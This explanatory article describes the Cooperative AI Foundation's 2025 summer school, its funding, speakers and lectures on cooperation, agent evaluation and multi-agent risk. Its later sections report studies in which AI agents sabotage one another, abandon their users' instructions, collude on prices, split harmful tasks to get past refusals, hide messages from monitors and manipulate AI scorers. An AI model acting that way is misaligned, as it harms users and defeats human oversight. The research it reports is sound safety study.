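# The Cooperative AI Summer School 2025

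## What the summer school was and who ran it

The Cooperative AI Summer School 2025 was a residential course on how AI systems cooperate, or fail to, with each other and with people. It ran from Wednesday 9 to Sunday 13 July 2025 in Marlow, an English town west of London. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a UK charity, organised it. In CAIF's write-up that August, *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, the charity's managing director reported that over 65 students and early-career professionals attended. The 2025 school was the third edition, after London in 2023 and Santa Cruz, California, in 2024, and a fourth followed in Toronto in August 2026.

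The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) wanted to introduce newcomers to a young field. Its web page for the course, *Summer School 2025*, promised lectures on the field's "foundations", meaning its aims, key concepts and theories, and on its "frontiers", meaning recent research on topics such as language models and multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Shah (2025), in *Cooperative AI Summer School*, circulated the call for applications to an academic mailing list in mid-January, about six months before the school. CAIF invited people from AI and computer science, and from neighbouring subjects such as economics and sociology.

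### Cooperative AI and the prisoner's dilemma

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can cooperate well with each other and with people, and how they can help people cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the field's basic difficulty. It is the best-known example in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

In this example, two firms share a computer network, and each has an AI agent that sends the firm's jobs to the network. An agent is any person or AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Each agent can cooperate, by holding back some jobs at busy times, or defect, by sending everything at once. The agents choose at the same time, and only once. In each cell below, the first number is the gain to agent A's firm and the second is the gain to agent B's.

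| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Agent A does not know what B will do, but defecting gives A a higher payoff either way. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The table is symmetrical, so the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

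Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, because an agent that switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive setting, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both agents prefer 3 each to 1 each, but each would most like to defect while the other cooperates.

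Each agent in this story competently pursues its own firm's interest, and a tester who examined either one alone would find nothing wrong with it. This is much of the case for making cooperative AI a separate field. In its 2024 strategy, the Cooperative AI Foundation argued that systems that are perfectly safe on their own may still contribute to harm when they interact with others, and that only a tiny fraction of the world's AI research capacity had gone into understanding and improving such interactions.

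One way out is to change the payoffs. Suppose the firms sign a contract under which a defector pays a fine of *f* points. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 5 − *f*, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if *f* is above 2. Defecting against a defector yields 1 − *f*, which is less than the 0 from cooperating if *f* is above 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does. Enforcing the contract is harder than setting the fine, because somebody has to notice the defection and collect the fine, and both sides have to believe in advance that this will happen.

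More cooperation between agents can also be bad for everyone else. If the two agents set prices for rival shops, the 3, 3 outcome is a cartel, and customers pay higher prices. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) therefore writes in its strategy that it seeks to "control" cooperation between AI systems rather than "encourage" it, because such cooperation is sometimes undesirable. The skills that help agents cooperate can also be misused. The ability to make binding promises would solve the problem of the two firms above, but it would also let an agent make binding threats, and an agent that understands others well can deceive them well. CAIF therefore aims for "differential progress", which means advancing the abilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of circumstances faster than those that are equally useful for manipulation or coercion. How cleanly anyone can separate the two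 kinds of ability is an open question.

### The foundation and its money

CAIF registered as a charity in England and Wales on 12 December 2022. Open Charities' *Cooperative AI Foundation* lists the charity's two legal purposes. The first is to advance education and research for the public benefit, with a focus on "cooperative intelligence", which its governing text defines as methods for achieving or enhancing cooperation with other AI systems or with humans. The second is to protect public health and safety by promoting the safe use, development and regulation of AI. A summer school falls most directly under the first purpose.

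Allan Dafoe, who later chaired the Cooperative AI Foundation's board, and colleagues announced the organisation in a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021, before it was registered. On its first website, the foundation described an "initial" commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. The funder became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an entry in the reference section of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Another entry there, *Cooperative AI Foundation*, gives the funder's present name as Macroscopic Ventures.

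The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* records $3.0 million of income as that year's instalment of a four-year, $11.4 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) records a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures. These are almost certainly the same commitment in two currencies, because Macroscopic and Polaris are the same funder, the terms are the same, and the amounts match at the end-of-2023 rate of about $1.27 to the pound.

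The $11.4 million is most likely the larger part of the original $15 million, set out as a payment schedule, though this is an inference from the figures. In late 2025, well after the four-year commitment began, CAIF's website still gave its backing from Macroscopic Ventures as $15 million, a figure CAIF would probably have raised if the $11.4 million were additional. CAIF also took in £2.42 million in 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation*. That was roughly $3 million at the time, which brings the total to a little under $15 million when added to the $11.4 million, although CAIF may have had other income before 2022. Adding the $15 million and $11.4 million to get $26.4 million therefore probably counts most of the money twice.

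CAIF depends on a single donor, Macroscopic Ventures. Grants made up £2.36 million of CAIF's £2.37 million income in 2024, and nearly all of that came from the Macroscopic instalment. The funder also has a say in how CAIF is run, because Jesse Clifton, one of its grantmaking officers, became a trustee on 6 June 2025, five weeks before the school opened.

CAIF spent £1.73 million in 2024, including about £1.03 million on grants and £250,000 on events, among them that year's summer school and a retreat for senior researchers. The trustees recorded £7,038 of income under "event funding", less than 3% of what the events cost, so even if participants paid towards their places, the donor's money covered most of the cost.

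CAIF listed itself as the only sponsor of the 2025 school, so the school was its own programme, which its staff designed and ran. CAIF kept control of the syllabus, the speakers and the choice of participants. It also supports newcomers through other organisations. In 2024 it paid £54,544 to MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety research. In its strategy, CAIF groups the school with research grants, PhD fellowships and the senior retreat as field-building, which means bringing people, money and shared knowledge into a research area.

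### The week in Marlow

Participants stayed at the Crowne Plaza hotel in Marlow for four nights. There was no online version, although CAIF later put recordings of the talks on YouTube. Participants could prepare with CAIF's online curriculum, which CAIF had set up in 2024 as an introduction to the field.

Lectures were the core of the programme and ranged from game theory and the testing of AI agents to security and democratic decision-making. Each speaker also held office hours, which were open, informal group conversations, and CAIF set aside time for one-to-one meetings. Participants presented their own research in poster sessions and short "lightning talks", which the managing director counted among the liveliest parts of the week. The poster sessions took place on 10 and 11 July, according to a blog post by Manuela Chacon-Chamorro, a doctoral researcher who took part, written two days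 after the school closed (Chacon-Chamorro (2025), in *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*).

Everyone also joined a team project. CAIF set the challenges, which ranged from the gradual loss of human influence over decisions to the measurement of traits that make an AI agent a good or bad partner. Chacon-Chamorro's team worked on truthfulness and proposed measuring it by what an agent leaves out. This is harder than catching false statements, because an agent may omit a relevant fact to gain an advantage, to withhold dangerous information, or by accident, and the omission looks the same from outside in all three cases. The team had one session for the project, so it did not test the measure.

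Throughout the week CAIF also polled participants with Pol.is, an online tool in which people submit statements and vote on each other's. Participants broadly agreed that it is better for AI systems to be cautiously cooperative than overly trusting. They split over whether AI systems will need explicit rules about when cooperation is appropriate. CAIF published these results without vote counts, so they show which way opinion leaned but give little indication of how strongly.

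The web page listed eleven speakers, with these posts at the time:

| Speaker | Post in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Zarinah Agnew | Research Director, The Collective Intelligence Project |
| Nora Ammann | Technical Specialist, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), UK |
| Vincent Conitzer | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University and University of Oxford |
| Lewis Hammond | Research Director, CAIF |
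| Kate Larson | Professor, University of Waterloo; Research Scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Ariel Procaccia | Professor, Harvard University |
| Christian Schroeder de Witt | Postdoctoral Research Assistant, University of Oxford |
| Audrey Tang | Cyber Ambassador, Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Taiwan |
| Cecilia Elena Tilli | Associate Director (Research and Grants), CAIF |
| Eugene Vinitsky | Assistant Professor, New York University |
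| Michael Wellman | Professor, University of Michigan |

Six of the eleven held university posts. Larson, who was also a professor, was the only one then working at a company that builds frontier AI systems.

Five of the eleven speakers had a formal tie to the organiser, CAIF. Hammond and Tilli were on its staff, Tang had joined its board of trustees on 15 May 2025, and CAIF lists Conitzer and Larson among its advisers. Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, also shared CAIF's principal backer, Polaris Ventures, which committed $3 million in September 2021 to help establish the lab. Newcomers at Marlow therefore got a fair part of their understanding of what cooperative AI is, and which of its problems matter most, from the people who decide what CAIF funds. The other six speakers brought agendas of their own, and it would be hard to assemble a strong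 programme in such a small field without overlaps of this kind.

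## Lectures on game theory, learning and testing

Five of the talks at Marlow dealt with how two competent agents can both end up worse off than they need to be, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Vincent Conitzer and Kate Larson lectured on the theory of when cooperation lasts, Eugene Vinitsky on training agents to work with people, and Michael Wellman and Cecilia Tilli on testing agents that interact. CAIF's write-up covers each talk in two or three sentences. The lecturers' papers and teaching notes explain the ideas more fully, though the talks may have used other examples.

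### Agents that can read each other's code

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Conitzer compared cooperation among people with cooperation among AI agents, and showed how the nature of AI systems could allow kinds of cooperation that people cannot achieve. Conitzer had discussed similar ideas nineteen months earlier in a talk, *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer, 2023), which covered "tragedies of algorithmic interaction" and how the differences between AI systems and people might help to avoid them.

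One such difference is that an AI agent runs on code, which another agent can in principle read. Game theorists study this with program games. Each player submits a program, which receives the other player's program as input and then chooses whether to cooperate or defect. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player gains by submitting a different program.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two firms earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If both submit a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical to it, each firm earns 3. If firm A submits a different program, B's program defects and A earns 1 at best. Neither firm gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the firms meet only once and have no contract. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's code does not guarantee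 cooperation.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved a more general result in 2004. Programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that the players could reach by acting independently, provided each player gets at least the amount that the others cannot stop it from getting. For the firms that amount is 1, because a firm can always defect. The possible outcomes therefore include both firms getting 3, but also unequal ones. For example, if A defects half the time while B always cooperates, A gets 4 on average and B gets 1.5. The agents still have to settle which of these outcomes to aim for.

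Trivial differences between agents would break the arrangement. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one agent written in the programming language C++ and another in Python, which would defect against each other even if they followed the same rule. Two firms with different programmers would almost certainly have the same problem.

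Later researchers relaxed the requirement of identical code. One proposal is a program that cooperates if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other will cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that the different proof-based programs also cooperate with each other. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible, and most current AI agents run on such networks.

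Cooper and colleagues therefore work with simulation. In a 2019 design by Oesterheld, a program cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other agent's program and copies what it does. Two such programs simulate each other in a nested chain, and each run has probability ε of ending it. When ε is 0.1, the chain ends after nine simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates and each program above it copies that choice, so both agents cooperate. If one agent always defects instead, its opponent cooperates only one time in ten, so the defector earns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average, less than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation.

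With three or more players this design fails, because each program has to simulate at least two others and new simulations start faster than old ones end. Cooper and colleagues gave all the programs a shared stream of random numbers, which lets them coordinate how deeply the simulations are nested. This recovers almost the full range of outcomes in Tennenholtz's result. They also proved that simulation cannot recover the full range without shared randomness.

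Agents may not find these solutions by themselves. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), a 2020 experiment by Hutter found that agents that repeatedly switched to their best response to each other failed to reach the cooperative equilibria. An agent also needs some assurance that the code it reads is the code its counterpart will run. This is easiest to arrange on shared infrastructure, for example with smart contracts, which are programs that a blockchain executes automatically.

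### Coalitions and the division of gains

Larson's talk was about groups of more than two agents, where some members can cooperate at the expense of the rest. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that Larson asked when agents would want to leave a coalition, and whether each agent's payoff reflects what it contributes. *Cooperative Game Theory*, a set of university lecture notes (Larson, 2008), introduces the concepts of the core and the Shapley value with almost word for word the same questions, so the talk very probably covered both.

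Cooperative game theory starts from what each possible group *S* can earn by itself, written *v*(*S*), and does not model individual moves. A division of the total earnings is in the core if every group *S* receives at least *v*(*S*), so no group gains by leaving.

Suppose agents A and B can earn 66 together, A and C can also earn 66, and all three can earn 90. Every other group, including each agent alone, earns 0. If the three split 90 equally, A and B get 60 between them, so they would leave C and earn 66. They stay only if C receives at most 24, and by the same reasoning B can receive at most 24. The core is therefore every division that gives B and C between 0 and 24 each and A the rest. It includes giving all 90 to A, which is stable but hardly fair, since A earns nothing alone.

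The Shapley value is a standard of fairness. If the agents join a group one at a time, each agent's credit is the amount its arrival adds to the group's earnings. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 66 | 24 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 24 | 66 |
| B, A, C | 66 | 0 | 24 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
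| C, A, B | 66 | 24 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **52** | **19** | **19** |

A and B now receive 71 together, more than the 66 they could earn without C, and the same is true for A and C, so everyone stays. But the fair division is not always stable. If all three agents together earned 78 instead of 90, the Shapley value would be 48, 15 and 15, and A and B would leave because their combined 63 is less than 66. According to Larson's notes, the Shapley value and the core have no general relationship. The Shapley value is sure to lie in the core only in special cases, such as games where an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one within it.

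Sometimes no stable division exists. In one of Larson's examples, four parties with 45, 25, 15 and 15 seats can share $100 billion if they assemble 51 votes. The largest party can form a majority with any one of the others, and the three smaller parties can form one without it. Whatever the division, some majority can do better by excluding the other parties. The Shapley value still assigns $50 billion to the largest party and about $16.7 billion to each of the others. The party with 25 seats gets no more than those with 15 because it is no more useful in forming a majority.

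These checks become impractical as the number of agents grows. Three agents can form seven groups, and thirty can form more than a billion. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Kaisers and colleagues, 2024), which Larson co-wrote at Google DeepMind, proposed algorithms that approximate the core by sampling groups step by step instead of solving one very large optimisation problem. The algorithms still depend on knowing what each group could earn, and for AI agents in a real market, finding that out may be harder than computing the core.

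### Learning to work with people

Vinitsky spoke about how an agent learns to cooperate with people, whereas Conitzer's and Larson's theories take the agents' choices or earnings as given. The Cooperative AI Foundation says the talk was about learning from little or no human data, which is expensive and often lacks the rare situations that matter most. A month earlier, Vinitsky had spoken on "robustness to humans without human data" at a workshop of CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, so the Marlow audience may have heard a version of that talk.

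The main technique for training agents without human data is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. The copies improve as the agent does, so it can go from random moves to expert play in simulation alone. This works very well in chess, where a strong strategy is strong against anyone. Driving is harder because it depends on shared conventions. Cars trained this way could all learn to keep left and never hit each other, but would be dangerous on a road where people keep right.

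Engineers can write the conventions into the reward by hand, but this is laborious. GIGAFLOW, a 2025 self-play driving system that Vinitsky helped to develop, needed nine separately tuned reward terms. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses a small amount of human data instead. Vinitsky is a co-author, and CAIF partly funded the lead author. The study came out eleven months after the school, so it cannot be what the participants heard, but it shows how this line of work developed.

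The researchers trained a simple model, the anchor, to imitate about 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then trained a new agent by self-play in simulated traffic, with a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training minimised *L* + λ*D*, where *L* is the usual self-play objective, *D* measures how far the agent's choices diverge from the anchor's, and λ sets how much that divergence counts. The agent practised for the equivalent of about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

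The team tested each agent in 10,000 recorded traffic scenes that it had not seen in training. The agent drove one car while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The team compared its method with self-play alone and with SMART, a leading system that learns mainly by imitating human drivers.

| Training method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
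| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and sixty times as much data brought no further improvement. The remaining collisions were also milder. With the anchor, 2.0% of them happened at more than 15 miles per hour, the speed above which the risk of serious injury rises sharply, compared with 23.3% of collisions under self-play alone. However, the anchored agents left the road about twice as often as the self-play agents, so safety improved less overall than the collision figures suggest.

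The bigger weakness is that recorded drivers do not react, for example by braking when a car cuts in. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained some agents directly against the recordings. These agents had the lowest at-fault collision rate of all in the recorded scenes, at 0.2% to 0.3%, but their rate was 0.8% to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored agents' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. The study is good evidence that a little human data steers self-play towards human habits, but weaker evidence about how these agents would cope with people on a real road.

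### Scoring agents against each other

Wellman spoke about how an agent's score depends on which other agents are in the test. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, he covered the difficulty of evaluating learning agents when the other agents adapt to them, and "meta-game analysis" as a way to make progress. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) sets out the approach, which treats the choice between training methods as a game in which each player picks a training method and sends the resulting agent to play.

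The evaluator first trains agents with each method, simulates every pairing many times, and records the average payoffs in a table. The table below uses invented numbers for a bargaining task with three existing methods, called Hard, Soft and Weak, and a new one. Each row gives a method's average payoff against each existing method.

| Method | vs Hard | vs Soft | vs Weak | Plain average | Against the equilibrium mix |
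|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Soft | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Weak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The evaluator then looks for an equilibrium of this table. A half-and-half mix of Hard and Soft is one. Against that mix, Hard earns 3 (half of 0 plus half of 6), and so does Soft (half of 2 plus half of 4). No other method earns more, so nobody has a reason to switch.

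Finally, the evaluator scores each method by its regret, which is how much less it earns against the equilibrium mix than the best available method does. The new method earns 2.5 and the best earns 3, so its regret is 0.5. It would have ranked first by plain average, but only because it exploits Weak, which no sensible opponent would use. If it had earned more than 3, the mix would no longer have been an equilibrium, and the evaluator would have had to solve the enlarged table again.

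Because training involves chance, two runs of the same method can produce agents that bargain quite differently. Li and Wellman therefore run each training method several times from different random starting points. They resample those runs to build many versions of the table, which gives a range of scores for each method instead of a single number. They applied this to negotiation games and found that agents generally did better when they searched ahead during play than when they relied on training alone.

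Many games have several equilibria, and a method's regret can depend on which one the evaluator picks. Li and Wellman favour the equilibrium with the most evenly spread mix, because it rewards agents that cope with a wide range of rational opponents. They also note that if opponents are likely to be irrational in some known way, the evaluator should measure regret against that behaviour instead. This matters for Vinitsky's problem, since human drivers hardly behave like an equilibrium mix. The table contains only the methods somebody thought to include, so a method with low regret may still do badly against a new kind of opponent.

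### What agents can do and what they tend to do

A regret score ranks agents in one game but gives little indication of how they would behave in another. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tilli's talk set out a systematic way to analyse the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to. It divided these properties into capabilities (what an agent can do) and dispositions (what it tends to do). Tilli published a fuller argument in November 2025 in the Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, which calls dispositions "propensities".

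The distinction matters for deception, for example. An agent that never deceives in a test may be unable to deceive, or able but not inclined to. The test results look the same in both cases, but the precautions needed are different. The first agent could become deceptive as it grows more capable, while the second could change if someone retrains it for another purpose. Some dispositions can also be good or bad depending on the context. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives the example of punitiveness, which can support cooperation or cause conflict.

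Tilli argues that running language models through more prisoner's dilemmas would help little. The games are too simple to generalise from, and more complex ones make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models have probably met the classic games in their training data, and a change of wording can alter their choices even when the payoffs stay the same. A model may also "cooperate" because it is bad at pursuing its own interests, which would make the result falsely reassuring. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and this will probably become a bigger problem as agents improve, while strategic incompetence should become a smaller one.

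The alternative is to study one property at a time, in many different tasks. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent has the property and, separately, how the property affects the outcomes of interactions between agents. As an example of the second measurement, Tilli cites a 2024 experiment by Piatti and colleagues, in which language models managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. The post lists 27 properties, including altruism, spite, keeping commitments, and the ability to predict others and to judge which coalitions to join. Experts at CAIF's 2025 retreat for senior researchers, a separate event from the school, helped draw up the list.

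The main uncertainty is whether properties measured one by one predict what a group of agents will do. Tilli concedes that the results could be sensitive to how researchers define each property, and proposes checking the predictions against full simulations. A later workshop paper, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds "interactive" properties that appear only in relation to other agents. This addition seems necessary because agents that look harmless one at a time can still do badly together.

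*Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online curriculum that includes an hour of material by Tilli, asks students whether they would choose an assistant that always puts the common good first or one that puts them first. Most people and companies would probably want the second, so a cooperative agent also has to be good at looking after its user's interests, or few people will use it.

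Participants tried this kind of analysis themselves in the final session, when Chacon-Chamorro and teammates proposed their omission-based measure of truthfulness. To count omissions, a tester has to establish what the agent knew and what the listener needed, which is feasible in a simulation where the tester controls both. It is harder to tell strategic omissions from accidental ones and from those made for safety. Chacon-Chamorro calls this a central challenge but proposes no method. A tester could, for example, give the agent the same facts repeatedly and vary only whether withholding them benefits the agent. An agent that forgets at random should omit about as much in either case, while one that hides facts for advantage should omit more when it benefits. Omissions made for safety should depend on how dangerous the information is, not on the benefit to the agent. An agent that recognised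 the test could still defeat it by being candid until it ended.

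## Lectures on multi-agent risks and democratic decision-making

Christian Schroeder de Witt and Nora Ammann spoke at Marlow about what could go wrong as AI agents spread through society. Ariel Procaccia, Audrey Tang and Zarinah Agnew spoke about how technology could help large groups of people make decisions. CAIF had set out many of the dangers in a long report five months earlier, and five of its 44 authors lectured at the school: Hammond, Conitzer, Larson, Schroeder de Witt and Wellman.

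### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures by what the agents want and whether they should cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. In conflict, their goals differ, and the result could have been better for some of them and worse for none, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In collusion, they cooperate when they should compete.

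To study miscoordination, the team ran its own experiment with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull to the left. In 40 simulated encounters, the two models failed to clear a path 31 times, while models without this training failed twice. Testing either trained model only among drivers from its own country would probably have revealed no problem.

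The example of conflict is the shared-resource experiment by Piatti and colleagues, which Tilli also drew on. Fifteen language models fished a lake, grazed a common pasture and managed industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations as an example of collusion. Many stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017, and margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Such algorithms can collude without being programmed to, because they can learn that matching a rival's high price is more profitable than undercutting it.

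Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing its own side's interests. When their report came out, developers were still testing AI systems one at a time.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides newer evidence from experiments on groups of the company's own Claude models. In one experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that should have led the group to choose the other. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Across 400 runs per model, groups of the Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups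 of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. The agents either kept their private facts to themselves or failed to press them once the others seemed to agree.

In a second experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. The copies did not know about each other at first. With every model tested, they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, disabling their accounts and writing programs that repeatedly shut down their work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

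More capable agents were not reliably more peaceful, because they often locked their rivals out before making peace. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest for which version of the software ran fastest, and the losers gave way. This ended the fight, but asking a person to decide would have been better, because the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

Anthropic also tested a version of the two firms' problem with the shared network. Agents that had no way to coordinate flooded a job queue with requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. In a pricing game, three to eight agents with identical costs sold goods, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny, which makes the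 explanation of the German petrol prices more plausible.

These groups consisted of copies of one model, which tend to make the same choices and therefore the same mistakes. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real use, so the figures are a poor guide to how often such failures will happen there.

### Security as a precondition for safety

Schroeder de Witt spoke about multi-agent security, which means protecting systems of many interacting AI agents from harm. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the talk covered threats that arise or grow when agents interact, and presented security as a foundation of human cooperation and a precondition for AI safety. Safety here means preventing a system from causing harm.

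One threat that exists only with several AI systems is that someone can split a harmful task between them. Developers train their strongest models to refuse such tasks, and weaker models often cannot do them. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, Jones and colleagues gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong model and the openly harmful parts to a weaker one with fewer restrictions. When the task was to produce insecure code, the pair succeeded 43% of the time, while single models succeeded less than 3% of the time. The strong model could therefore contribute to harm even if it passed every test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

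Other threats are familiar but spread further in a network of agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) lists privacy breaches, disinformation and corrupted training data among those that can spread quickly. If agents act on each other's messages, an attacker who deceives one agent may affect many others, and their owners may struggle to find where the problem started.

How far deception spreads among agents depends partly on how readily they believe what they are told. Anthropic tested this with an agent that chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

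Plans that use one AI system to supervise another illustrate the claim that safety depends on security, because they fail if the supervised system can manipulate its supervisor or slip messages past it. In a 2024 study by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Hammond and colleagues gave a small model, Llama 2 7B, 120 invented documents that mentioned how to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another AI system, and never when told that the scorer was human. These models are old, and the researchers had in effect taught Llama to manipulate the scorer, so the rates matter less than the fact that the models did these things.

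Schroeder de Witt's claim is convincing for any agent that an attacker could take over, even if the agent otherwise behaves well. But security alone does not make agents safe, since Anthropic's agents sabotaged each other without any attacker. Hammond and colleagues recommend security measures such as closer monitoring, logs that reveal tampering and permanent identifiers for agents, but they warn that more monitoring could expose the private business of the people the agents serve.

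### Gradual disempowerment

Ammann's talk was about a danger that requires neither an attacker nor a sudden advance in AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes it as the risk that AI could over time displace people from decision-making at all levels. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Ammann co-wrote and that introduced the term, build the argument in steps:

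1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also need their work, taxes and cooperation.
3. AI could do most of what the systems now need people for. Companies and states that refuse to use it would fall behind those that do.
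4. As the systems come to need people less, people lose influence over them, including the influence they exercise deliberately. A worker whom an employer can easily replace gains little by going on strike.
5. Losses in one system cause losses in the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying for rules that suit them.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could eventually lose any meaningful control over resources and events, perhaps for good. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power and each one does exactly what its immediate user asks.

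The argument depends heavily on the second step, and history offers some support for it. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, so most people have had money to spend because somebody needed their work. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Even dictators need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. However, oil states still have human rulers, so the comparison is better evidence that most people would lose influence than that everyone would.

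*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, mainly objects that if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, people who own companies and land will still receive income from them when wages disappear, and officials will still hold their offices. There are few leading countries and AI companies, so perhaps dozens of people would need to coordinate, and truthful AI advisers would warn them of what was coming. The notes conclude that the likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few people. They estimate that the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely, unless AI systems pursue their own goals.

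Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* compares arguments of this kind to a shell game. Critics argue that people will keep their influence over one system by assuming they keep it over another, where it is just as much in doubt. For example, a government could tax AI companies and share out the money, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Another reply is that people can keep formal power but lose real control. British governments, for instance, act in the name of a King who decides very little. AI systems that serve a company or ministry might similarly put the institution's interests before those of the people nominally in charge.

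This reply gives good reason to doubt that a title or a shareholding would protect its owner indefinitely, but it does not explain how a few rich and well-advised people would fail to notice, or fail to act together if they did. Both sides accept that most people could lose their influence, which would be bad in itself. They disagree mainly about whether anyone would keep it. The notes also suggest that a slow process leaves time to respond, though that is less reassuring if the people most able to respond are the ones who gain from it.

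### Writing statements that represent a group

Procaccia spoke about using AI to give people more say through generative social choice, which applies the mathematics of voting to questions with no fixed list of answers. In an ordinary vote, people can only choose among the options on the ballot. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, for example, British voters could choose to remain in the European Union or leave it, but not anything in between.

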